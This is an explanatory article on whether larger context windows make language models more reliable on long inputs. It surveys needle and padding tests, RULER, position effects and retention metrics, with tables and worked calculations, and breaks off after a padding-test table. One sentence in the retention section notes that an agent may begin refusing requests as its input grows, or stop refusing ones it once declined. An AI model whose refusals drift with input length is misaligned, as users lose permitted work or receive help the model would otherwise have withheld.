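# Does a larger context window make language models more robust? Evidence from needle and padding tests

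## What a context window is and what robustness to length would mean

A language model's context window is the largest amount of text the model can handle in one call. The first GPT model, in 2018, could hold about a page. The leading models of late 2026 can hold several long novels. Whether that growth has made models dependable on long inputs is a separate question, which researchers have studied mainly in two ways. In a needle test, they plant a piece of information in a long text and ask the model for it. In a padding test, they add irrelevant text to a problem the model can already solve and check whether it still solves it.

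### Tokens, capacity and input length

Language models process text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, or punctuation marks. Google's *Understand and count tokens* says that a token is about four characters and that 100 tokens are 60 to 80 English words. The usual rule of thumb is three quarters of a word per token.

The rule is only approximate, because each model family has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Anthropic changed the tokenizer for its Claude models in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a million tokens come to about 555,000 words with the current tokenizer and about 750,000 with the older one. One window can therefore hold about a quarter less English than another with the same token limit.

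In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) define the window size as the maximum number of tokens that a model can process in one call. Input length is the number of tokens actually in a call, and it may be far smaller. By their count, *The Great Gatsby* is about 64,000 tokens long, or about 6% of a million-token window.

A context window usually has to hold the model's output as well as its input. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts the response towards the limit, along with any reasoning the model writes before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output. The longest document a user can submit is therefore about 12% shorter than the full window.

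Capacity also depends on where a model runs. Claude Opus 4.8 has a window of 1 million tokens on Anthropic's API and 200,000 on Microsoft's Foundry service, while Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives 500,000 for the chat product. If the underlying model is the same in all three places, as the shared name implies, only the operator's limit differs, and there is no reason to expect the model to handle a 50,000-token report differently in any of them.

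Users also don't have to fill a large context window. Belcak and colleagues ran long tasks on frontier models with frequent compaction, which keeps the input short by replacing the accumulated history with a summary. They found little or no loss of accuracy.

### How windows grew

*The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) lists window sizes by year from 2017. The earlier rows of the table come from that list, and most of the recent ones come from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page, Anthropic's *Models overview* and OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra.

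| Year | Model | Context window (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Original transformer | 512 | Eliav |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 512 | Eliav |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 2,048 | Eliav |
| 2022 | ChatGPT | 4,096–8,192 | Eliav |
| 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | Eliav |
| 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | Eliav |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,048,576 (input alone) | Google |
| 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 2,000,000 | Eliav |
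| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | OpenAI |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | Anthropic |

The 2017 entry is best read as an order of magnitude, since the original transformer was a translation system that worked on sentences. From 512 to 2 million is a factor of about 3,900, or twelve doublings in nine years, one every nine months or so. (Eliav's fitted curve has a doubling time of 14 months, which is slower than the table itself implies.)

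Most of the growth came in the fifteen months between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, when the largest window in the list grew more than a hundredfold. Since then, leading models have usually had a window of a million tokens, with outliers such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which Eliav lists at 10 million. Small models have recently caught up. The window of Anthropic's cheapest model line, Haiku, grew from 200,000 tokens in version 4.5 to 1 million in version 5.5.

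### What attention does with a long input

Nearly all of these models are transformers, and the operation that lets a transformer relate one part of a text to another is attention. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and computes three vectors from it: a query, a key and a value. To process a given token, the model multiplies that token's query with the key of every token up to that point, which yields one score per pair. A high score means that the earlier token counts for a lot in processing the current one. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares, and the model then takes the average of the value vectors, weighted by those shares. In the standard notation,

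$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a manageable range.

Softmax raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, the total is 11.11, and the shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Shares always sum to one and none is exactly zero, so adding any token to the input, however irrelevant, reduces the shares of the tokens already there. The size of the reduction depends on the scores, and the relevant token's loss can be negligible if it scores far above the rest.

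This alone is a poor basis for predicting reliability, because a real model repeats the operation across many layers, with several sets of queries and keys in each. Layers can also differ in how much of the input they cover. Belcak and colleagues describe Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google with a window of 256,000 tokens, in which some layers compute attention over only 1,024 tokens and others over the whole input.

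Early context windows were small because attention over long inputs took too much computation. Attention compares pairs of tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, according to *Why long context fails*, a lesson on the teaching site DeepLearning.AI. A thousand tokens make about a million pairs, and a million tokens make about a trillion. More efficient ways of computing attention, together with changes to how models encode position, made million-token windows feasible.

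Position needs encoding because the formula above contains no trace of word order. If somebody shuffled the earlier tokens, each would keep its score. A common remedy is rotary position encoding, which turns each query and key vector by an angle proportional to the token's place in the text. For a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, with $R$ standing for a rotation and $\theta$ for a fixed angle,

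$$(R_{m\theta}\,q)\cdot(R_{n\theta}\,k)=q\cdot R_{(n-m)\theta}\,k$$

so the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are and not on where the pair sits. In practice the model does this for many pairs of dimensions at once, with a different $\theta$ for each, which lets it register both small and large distances. Training on actual texts then fixes what the model does with each distance. A distance longer than any in the training texts is new to it, and this is one reason a window has a limit at all.

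Eliav adds that the scores tend to shrink with distance under rotary encoding, and considers this the root cause of a well-known weakness: models often miss information in the middle of a long input while finding it at the beginning and the end. That explanation seems incomplete, because if only distance from the end mattered, the beginning would be the worst place for a fact rather than one of the best.

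### Retention and effective context length

Robustness to length is how little a model's behaviour on a fixed task changes when irrelevant text is added. The task must be fixed because difficulty doesn't depend on length alone. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, stress that inputs of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty, because one question needs a single passage and another needs evidence from all over the document. If a model does worse on a long report than on a short memo, the cause may be the length or the questions, and only a test that keeps the questions the same can separate them.

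With the task fixed, the simplest measure is retention. Write $A(L)$ for accuracy when the whole input is $L$ tokens long and $A_0$ for accuracy on the same problems with nothing added. Then

$$\text{retention}(L)=\frac{A(L)}{A_0}$$

and a model that added text does not disturb has a retention of 1 at every length.

Effective context length reduces such a curve to a single number. Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book of measurements on openly available models, defines it as the longest tested length at which the score on a stated task and metric still meets a stated threshold.

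A hypothetical model with a window of 1 million tokens solves 90% of a set of short problems, and 72% of the same problems when padding brings the input to 100,000 tokens. Its retention at that length is 72/90, or 0.8. If the tester requires at least 85% of baseline accuracy, the model needs to score 0.85 × 90%, or 76.5%, and it falls short. Unless accuracy recovers at greater lengths, its effective context length is under 100,000 tokens, less than a tenth of its window. This result depends a good deal on the threshold. At 75% of baseline, the model would need only 67.5%, and its effective length would be at least 100,000 tokens.

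The choice of task can matter even more. Verma tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, at roughly 2,000, 16,000 and 28,000 tokens, with 30 trials at each length. The model found four planted strings in all 30 trials at every length. On a second task, following a value through six dependent updates scattered over the text, it got 30 right at 2,000 tokens, 9 at 16,000 and 10 at 28,000. With the shortest input as the baseline, retention at 16,000 tokens was 1.0 for finding the strings and 0.3 for tracking the value. The effective length for tracking lay somewhere between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens, and Verma argues for reporting it as a range because the test had no usable result in between. On a third task, picking out the most common words, the model went from 29 right to 27, which could easily be chance with so few trials.

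Retention is a ratio, so it does not show how accurate a model is. A model that drops from 40% to 38% has a retention of 0.95 but is still much less accurate at the long length than one that drops from 95% to 80%. On questions with four options, guessing scores about 25%, so retention stays well above zero even when the model does no better than chance. Retention also leaves out behaviour other than accuracy. For example, a model that works as an agent, taking actions over many steps, may begin to refuse requests as its input grows, or stop refusing ones it used to turn down.

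### Three different claims

The statement that larger windows make models more robust can mean any of the following:

- (a) A model's accuracy stays flat up to the limit of its window.
- (b) Of two models, the one with the larger window does better on the same input.
- (c) Enlarging one model's window makes that model more reliable.

Claim (a), flat accuracy, is about a single model, and the relevant tests run one fixed task at many lengths. These include needle tests, padding tests, tests with added text that resembles the answer, and padded tasks for agents. Questions on real documents are less useful because their difficulty tends to change with length. If accuracy clearly falls inside the window on even one task, flat accuracy is false as a general claim. A perfect needle score supports it only for that kind of lookup, as the results for Qwen3-8B illustrate.

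The developers do not claim that a larger window makes a model more robust. Anthropic warns in its documentation that more context "isn't automatically better" and that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect it calls context rot. Qin and colleagues cite RULER, a 2024 benchmark, which found that the effective length of most models rarely exceeded half of the advertised window. RULER tested the models of its time, so its result is only weak evidence of how far a 2026 model falls short.

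Claim (b) is about choosing between models. Testing it means running many models on the same inputs and checking whether window size correlates with reliability. A buyer could use such a correlation without knowing its cause, but it is weak evidence about the effect of windows, because models with larger windows have mostly also been newer and better trained. Many leading models have also stopped at a million tokens, so window size hardly varies among them and cannot explain much of the difference in their reliability. Verma found large differences in reliability between models with the same window. The larger Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B got all 30 tracking problems right at every length where Qwen3-8B failed most of them. Verma does not attribute even this difference to the number of parameters. Comparing finished models can show that they differ, but identifying the cause requires a matched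 ablation, an experiment in which the models are alike in everything but one component.

The matched experiment is the only direct evidence for claim (c), that enlarging the window itself helps. Researchers extend one model's window and test the model before and after on inputs that fit both versions. Inputs that fit only the larger window would show a gain in capacity. For example, a 300,000-token document does not fit into a 200,000-token window, so enlarging the window helps with that document, but this doesn't show whether the model has become steadier on the 50,000-token inputs it could already accept. The test should also include short inputs, in case the extension made the model worse at those.

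One of these claims can hold when another fails. Suppose a second model has a window of 128,000 tokens and, like the invented model above, solves 90% of the short problems, but solves only 60% at 100,000 tokens. Accuracy is not flat for either model, so (a) fails. The model with the larger window does better on the same input, so (b) holds for this pair. These results don't show whether (c) holds. Perhaps the first model's developers trained it on more long documents, and it might have scored the same 72% if they had released it with a limit of 128,000 tokens.

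## Needle tests: finding planted facts in long text

Needle tests directly measure whether accuracy stays flat as text gets longer, because a tester can hide the same fact in texts of any length and ask the same question each time. Many models now make almost no errors on the simplest version. They do less well, and differ more from one another, when they have to find several facts, recognise a fact by its meaning, or combine facts.

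### The original test

The best-known version is by Greg Kamradt, who published the code in November 2023 as *Needle In A Haystack*. The haystack came from essays by Paul Graham, an investor who writes mostly about start-ups. The needle was a sentence saying that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to sit in Dolores Park with a sandwich on a sunny day.

Arize's *The Needle In a Haystack Test* describes the procedure. The tester cuts the essays to a chosen length and inserts the sentence at a chosen depth, from 0% (the top of the document) to 100% (the bottom). The model then has to name the best thing to do in San Francisco, using only the text provided. The tester scores the answer and repeats the trial at other depths and at other lengths up to the limit of the context window.

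*LLM Context Length Testing* charts the first results for two models. GPT-4, with a window of 128,000 tokens, was tested at 15 lengths and 15 depths, or 225 combinations, with two runs per combination at the larger lengths. In long inputs, it began to miss the planted sentence when it was between 10% and 50% of the way down, and scores for the affected combinations ranged from 0% to 85%. Claude 2.1, with a window of 200,000 tokens, was tested at 35 lengths and 35 depths, and GPT-4 graded its answers. Claude 2.1's accuracy fell progressively as the input grew.

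Each cell in these charts is based on very few trials. In *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user repeated the test with the same sentence and Graham's essays at 60,000 to 120,000 tokens, and GPT-4 found the sentence every time.

Near-perfect scores soon became normal. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models in *RULER* and found almost no errors on the plain version. This version is easy because the question repeats several of the needle's words, so attention has a close match to find. The needle is also out of place among essays on other subjects, and the answer requires no second fact. Developers often use such tests to evaluate their own models, which presumably gives them a reason to train for them.

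### What a perfect score leaves open

Take a model that finds the needle in all 125 trials of some test. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{125}$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{125}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/125}\approx 0.024$$

A perfect record over 125 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 2.4%, or one lookup in 42.

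That may not matter to someone with a single question, but errors add up in a task that draws on many facts. At 99% accuracy per fact, a task that needs 50 independent facts succeeds about 60% of the time ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.6$). At a failure rate of 2.4% per fact, it succeeds about 30% of the time. Showing with the same 95% confidence that a model is at least 99% accurate per fact takes 299 trials without a miss. To succeed at the 50-fact task 95% of the time, the model needs about 99.9% accuracy per fact, and showing that takes roughly 2,900 trials without a miss.

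These figures assume that failures are independent, but failures often cluster. GPT-4's misses in Kamradt's test lay in one region of the grid. When failures cluster, a model that finds one fact in a document is more likely to find the others, so it can succeed at the 50-fact task more often than the calculation suggests. A high average can also hide a region where the model fails often. After one success in a cell of the grid, the 95% upper confidence bound on that cell's failure rate is still 95%, and after two successes it is 78%.

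A needle test that every model passes also cannot detect small losses in accuracy. Verma ran one model with its stored keys and values at normal precision, then again at 8-bit precision, which saves memory. The model scored 92.0% on a set of short problems in one condition and 90.8% in the other, but it found a single needle in 8,000 tokens without error in both. The gap on the short problems may be noise, since the ranges across repeated runs overlapped, but the needle test would have been unlikely to reveal even a real loss of that size.

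### RULER: more needles and other tasks

Hsieh and colleagues designed RULER to keep the needle test's controllable length while making the work harder. It has thirteen tasks in four groups:

- Retrieval. The needles assign numbers or other values to keys, as in "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". Some tasks hide several needles and require one of them, while others require all the values for one key or the values for several keys.
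- Tracing. Statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 lie scattered through the text, and the model has to list every variable that has the value 12345.
- Aggregation. The model has to pick out the most frequent words in a long list.
- Question answering. A passage with the answer sits among other passages from the same collection.

Each model had to solve 500 examples of each task at six lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Hsieh and colleagues averaged the thirteen scores at each length and defined effective length as the longest input at which the average exceeded 85.6%. That was the score of Llama 2 7B, a small model with a 4,000-token window, at 4,000 tokens. Eight of the 17 models give an idea of the range:

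| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | Score at 4,000 tokens | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 66.6% |
| GLM4 9B | 1,000,000 | 64,000 | 94.7% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9% | 53.7% |
| Yi 34B | 200,000 | 32,000 | 93.3% | 77.3% |
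| GradientAI Llama 3 70B | 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 95.1% | 72.1% |
| LWM 7B | 1,000,000 | under 4,000 | 82.3% | 65.0% |

Four of the 17 models had an effective length of half their claimed window, and twelve had less. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed at every length tested, but the longest input filled only about an eighth of its window. The results for the other 16 contradict the claim that accuracy stays flat up to the limit, even though those models had almost perfect scores on the plain needle test.

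The effective lengths are coarse because the test lengths double at each step. A value of 64,000 means that the model fell below the threshold somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The threshold is also an absolute score, so effective lengths can hide large differences in robustness. GLM4 9B and Llama 3.1 70B both have an effective length of 64,000, but at 128,000 tokens GLM4 retains 88% of its 4,000-token score and Llama retains 69%. LWM 7B retains 79%, more than Llama, but never reaches the threshold because it scores poorly at every length.

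Hsieh and colleagues examined Yi 34B in more detail and found that it failed in several ways. It could retrieve a number attached to a word almost perfectly, but when the needle was a 32-digit identifier and the input was longer than 128,000 tokens, it sometimes returned only part of the identifier. Raising the number of needles from one to eight lowered its score by about 15 points. The prompt for one word-counting task began with a worked example, and at 128,000 tokens more than 80% of Yi's output was a copy of that example, which never happened with short inputs. A plain needle test would not reveal this last failure because it has little to do with finding information.

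RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues could not verify that they predict performance on real documents. The models they tested are also old by now. Verma's 2026 measurements show that newer small models do well on at least one similar task. Qwen3-8B could still retrieve four strings from 28,000 tokens but usually failed to track a value through six updates, while the more recent Qwen3.5-9B solved all 30 tracking problems at each of 2,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 28,000 tokens. It is unclear why the newer model did better, because the two differ in architecture and training and Verma ran them on different software versions. Thirty successes in 30 trials are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, and 28,000 tokens is a short input by current standards.

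### Wording, size and language of the needle

In all of RULER's retrieval tasks, the question and the needle share a key, which helps the model find the needle. Modarressi and colleagues removed this help in NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark whose name stands for "no literal matching". *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the needle places a character named Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two share no important words, so the model has to connect the opera house with the city to find the sentence about Yuki among thousands of others.

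This is closer to how people use long documents, since a reader who asks about a "termination fee" may need a clause about the "cost of early cancellation". It also makes a low score harder to interpret, because a model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House stands will fail even if the needle is the only sentence in the input. Retention is again the fair measure, since missing knowledge lowers the score in short text too. Chroma (2025), a database company, also used needles that match the question only in meaning. The tasks were deliberately simple, but performance fell as inputs grew.

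Short needles are harder to find than long ones. In more than 150,000 runs with eleven models, researchers varied the length of the document that contained the answer. On biomedical questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 48% with a short answer document, 62% with a medium one and 73% with a long one, all hidden among the same distracting documents. GPT-4o scored 77% with the short document and 98% with the long one, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 74% and 92%. Without distracting documents, Gemini scored 96% and the other two models scored 100%.

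Accuracy rose with longer answer documents even though they made the whole input longer, so the number of tokens cannot be what hurt the models here. The effect remained after controls for the needle's position and for how often the answer appeared in it. A longer document may attract more attention because it has more text that resembles the question. It may also provide better evidence, in which case part of the gain comes from that rather than from the needle being easier to find. Kamradt's needle was only one sentence long, but it was easy to spot because nothing around it was on the same subject.

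Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Needle in a Haystack*, varied the language of the passages. Each question was in English and had an answer passage available in several of seven languages. They surrounded the answer passage with others that a search system rated as relevant to the question but that did not contain the answer. The four models they tested were small and are now outdated. Accuracy fell moderately when the answer passage was in German or Spanish and much more when it was in Chinese or Arabic. Translating the surrounding passages while the answer passage stayed in English made little difference.

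These models also did worse on longer inputs. Mistral 7B, which has a window of 32,000 tokens, answered 57.9% of the questions when given only the answer passage, 45.5% at 8,000 tokens and 39.7% at 32,000. Hengle and colleagues counted a length as effective if the model lost at most a quarter of its baseline score, so Mistral's effective length was 8,000 tokens. On RULER, which uses different tasks and an absolute threshold, a Mistral model of the same version and size had an effective length of 16,000.

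### Where the needle sits

A needle's position can matter enough to ruin a test. In Verma's first test with several needles, Qwen3-8B implausibly found all of them in 25% of trials with four needles and 85% of trials with eight. With eight needles, the program had placed more of them near the end of the text, where they were easier to find. Verma discarded the result and fixed the positions.

In the classic experiment on position, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. They mixed that passage with 9, 19 or 29 others that a search system rated as relevant but that did not contain the answer, and varied its position. Accuracy was typically highest when the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle.

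The dip was large for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind the early ChatGPT. It answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when it had only the right passage and 56.1% from memory, with no passages. When the answer was in the middle of 20 or 30 passages, its accuracy in the worst case was lower than with no passages at all.

Liu and colleagues then replaced natural language with lists of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked the models to return the identifier paired with a given one. Claude 1.3 was almost perfect at every list length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the target pair was in the middle. They also tried stating the question before the material as well as after it. Because attention covers only earlier tokens, a question placed only at the end cannot influence how the model represents the documents. Repeating the question made the list lookup nearly perfect but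 hardly changed the results with the Wikipedia passages.

Several later experiments with longer inputs found no dip in the middle. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suspected that the dip depends on how full the window is. They tested six open models with windows between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens and filled each window to seven levels, from 6% to 100%. They placed a short relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text.

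One such passage conveys that Julie is younger than Julian and that Samantha is younger than Julie. Whether Julie is younger than Julian is a retrieval question, since the passage states the answer. Whether Samantha is younger than Julian is a reasoning question, since the model has to combine two statements. To measure the dip, Veseli and colleagues added up the middle's disadvantage against each end. With $a_F$, $a_M$ and $a_L$ for accuracy at the first, middle and last positions,

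$$\text{dip}=(a_F-a_M)+(a_L-a_M)$$

if both ends beat the middle, and zero otherwise. A model with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 85% would have a dip of 20 + 15, or 35 points.

Averaged over the models, the dip in accuracy in the middle of the input was largest when the input filled about a quarter of the window for reasoning and about 38% for retrieval. It shrank quickly once the window was more than half full, because accuracy at the beginning fell, not because the middle became easier. Accuracy at the end stayed about the same. With a full window, Llama 3 70B did best on reasoning questions when the passage came last and worst when it came first. Testing only for a U-shaped accuracy curve would therefore suggest that the problem had disappeared, even though the model had become less reliable on material at the start of its input.

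Fullness itself may not be the cause. Each of the six models has one window size, so a fuller window always meant a longer text for that model, and probably one of a length that was rarer in its training. Veseli and colleagues suggest that training mostly on short texts could explain the dip at short lengths. An older result from Liu and colleagues also counts against fullness. Versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo with 4,000-token and 16,000-token windows had nearly identical position curves on the same inputs, even though each input took up four times as large a share of the smaller window.

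The passage's position seems to affect mainly whether a model finds it. When the models answered the retrieval question correctly, they got the matching reasoning question right 72% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, and position made much less difference. When they answered the retrieval question incorrectly, they got 35% to 52% of the reasoning questions right, which is no better than guessing on a true-or-false question.

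The direction of the position effect also varies. In the experiments on needle size, Gemini 2.0 Flash found short answer documents in 94% of cases at the start of the input but only 33% near the end, the reverse of what Veseli and colleagues saw in full windows. With long answer documents, the rate fell from 84% to 65%. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise concludes that some models favour the beginning and others the end, and that the bias changes with length and task. It also cites a finding that position matters little in realistic search applications, where both correct and misleading passages can occupy good or bad positions.

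Newer models differ just as much. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) repeated Kamradt's grid with four inexpensive models from 2025, using ten lengths up to each model's limit and ten depths. The haystack was Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, and the needle was a paragraph of invented facts about its characters, which no model could know from training. Each model took a 30-question quiz for each of the 100 combinations of length and depth. Some questions asked for facts as stated, some required an inference, and the rest tested whether the model would make things up.

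| Model | Longest input (tokens) | Stated facts, whole grid | Stated facts, longest input | Inferences, whole grid | Inferences, longest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99.0% | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| ChatGPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89.0% | 95.8% | 88.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68.0% | 58.5% | 48.0% |

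Gemini and DeepSeek found stated facts almost equally well at every depth. Claude Haiku 4.5 still had the U-shape, with accuracy on inferences falling to nearly 50% in the middle, and ChatGPT-5 mini dropped to about 80% on stated facts at the halfway point. The weakness that Liu and colleagues described therefore persists in some models and is barely measurable in others. For Gemini, the results are good evidence that accuracy stays flat up to a million tokens on this kind of question. However, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili produced the shorter haystacks by summarising Balzac, so the surrounding text changed along with its length.

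Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also spread ten facts over a full window in various patterns. ChatGPT-5 mini got all ten right when most were near the two ends and none when they clustered around the middle, a difference they call highly significant (p ≈ 0.00001). That calculation treats the ten answers as independent, but each set of ten came from a single quiz, so one bad response could have made them all wrong. The same model usually found facts in the middle when they were together in one paragraph, so the zero score is weak evidence until it is replicated.

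The wording of the instructions had a clearer effect. In half of the quizzes, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili told the models not to make anything up and to say so if the text did not contain the answer. At the longest input, this instruction lowered ChatGPT-5 mini's score on stated facts from 89% to 72%, because the model often replied that facts were missing when they were there. The other three models lost at most two points.

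## Padding tests: adding irrelevant or blank text to a fixed problem

Needle tests mostly measure search, but users usually want a model to do something with what it finds. Padding tests measure how well it does this by adding irrelevant text to a problem the model can usually solve. The problem is the same with and without the padding, so a drop in accuracy cannot come from harder questions.

The tester still has to choose what to add, such as essays, copies of the problem or blank spaces, and whether to put it before, after or in the middle of the problem. Much of the disagreement about padding tests comes from these two choices.

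### Two facts in a few thousand tokens

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. One type is the age puzzle about Julie, Julian and Samantha that Veseli and colleagues later used in their position tests. Levy and colleagues kept the questions simple so that the models would do well without padding. When they padded each question from about 250 tokens to as many as 3,000, the average accuracy of five models, including GPT-4, fell from 92% to 68%. Guessing scores 50%, so the models' lead over chance shrank from 42 points to 18.

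In one version, the padding was only more copies of the two key paragraphs. Accuracy still fell as the input grew, even though the model had no irrelevant text to ignore and hardly any searching to do. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the drop was smaller than with irrelevant padding. Extracts from unrelated books lowered accuracy more in most models than paragraphs from other puzzles did, which Levy and colleagues had not expected. On longer inputs, the models also more often gave no answer, which counted as wrong, and developed a bias towards "false", so part of the loss was not strictly due to faulty reasoning.

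Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, compared SQuAD questions, which can be answered from a single passage, with HotpotQA questions, which require combining passages. For 200 questions of each kind, they extracted a window of up to 256 tokens containing the answer and put passages from other questions in front of it, leaving out any that contained the answer. A response counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, apart from details such as punctuation.

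| Model | Questions | Accuracy at 256 tokens | Accuracy at 2,048 tokens | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | HotpotQA | 57.5% | 30.5% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | HotpotQA | 50.5% | 26.0% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | SQuAD | 63.5% | 57.0% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | SQuAD | 54.5% | 52.0% | 0.95 |

Dhara and Sheth summarise this as nearly twice the loss on HotpotQA, but their scores show about four times the loss for GPT-4.1 (27.0 points against 6.5) and about ten times for the smaller model (24.5 against 2.5). The second ratio is unreliable because 2.5 points is a net change of five questions.

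They explain the gap with a simple model of attention. If attention were spread evenly, the share falling on a relevant passage of $|s|$ tokens in an input of $L$ tokens would be $|s|/L$, and a question that needs $k$ successful steps would have a chance of success

$$p_k(L)\propto\left(\frac{|s|}{L}\right)^k$$

Going from 256 to 2,048 tokens cuts the share to an eighth, so retention should be about 0.13 for one step and 0.02 for two. Measured retention is above 0.9 or close to it on SQuAD and about 0.5 on HotpotQA. The formula correctly predicts lower retention on HotpotQA but greatly overestimates the loss on both tasks, presumably because trained attention is far from even.

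A single 256-token window around the answer may leave out the second passage that a HotpotQA question needs. In that case the model had to supply the missing information from memory even in the shortest version, and extra passages on other subjects could easily distract it. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that padding lowers accuracy on questions of this type, but weaker evidence that the number of reasoning steps is the reason.

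### Problems that a model can recite but not solve

The most thorough padding test is by Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They tested how models perform on long inputs when they can find all the relevant text, because people usually blame failures on long inputs on the model not finding it.

They split each problem into evidence and a question, put the evidence first and the question last, and inserted padding between them. This resembles a long chat in which the user asks about something from the beginning. The evidence stayed in one piece, at the start of the input, where models tend to find things easily. There were four tasks:

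- Variable summation. The evidence lists the values of 50 variables, and the question asks for the sum of three of them.
- GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The evidence is the story along with worked steps, and the question asks for a specific quantity.
- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The evidence is the problem, and the four options come after the padding.
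- HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The evidence is the start of a function with a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest.

The main experiments used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B (with a 128,000-token window) and Mistral 7B (with a 32,000-token window). They first used Paul Graham's essays as padding, as in Kamradt's needle test. In a separate run, the models had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and any difference from the original counted as a failure.

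With 30,000 tokens of essays in the input, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, as many as with no padding, but its accuracy on the full set fell by 24.2 percentage points, from 63.2% to 39.0%. The 30 problems it failed to recite could account for at most 3 of those points. On variable summation, Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, although it still recited 83% of the problems.

Retrieval quality varied. At 30,000 tokens, Mistral's recitation score on MMLU fell by 28.9 points and its accuracy by 20.3 points, so poor retrieval may be enough to explain the loss of accuracy in that case. An input of that size almost fills Mistral's context window but takes up less than a quarter of Llama's.

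A more general weakness is that reciting and solving took place in separate runs. A model that copies a text does so one token at a time, and each copied word helps it locate the next. In the MMLU runs, by contrast, the prompt ended with "The correct option is", so the model had to read the problem, solve it and choose an option without writing out any reasoning. Exact recitation proves that the model could access the evidence, but not that it attended to the evidence equally well when it had to answer at once.

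### Spaces, masks and moved evidence

Because the content of essays can distract a model, Du and colleagues replaced the essays with blank spaces. They then masked the padding, which excludes it from the attention calculation. Softmax then divides attention among the same tokens as in the short problem, but the position numbers still count through the masked stretch, so the question sits 30,000 places after the evidence. In a last variant, they put the spaces before the whole problem, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other again.

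The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding are added. The unpadded scores come from the essay experiment.

| Model and task | Unpadded accuracy | Essays between | Spaces between | Masked padding between | Spaces before the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, variable summation | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
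| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |
| Mistral, variable summation | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 | −17.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 | −7.9 |
| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 | −10.1 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 | −9.8 |

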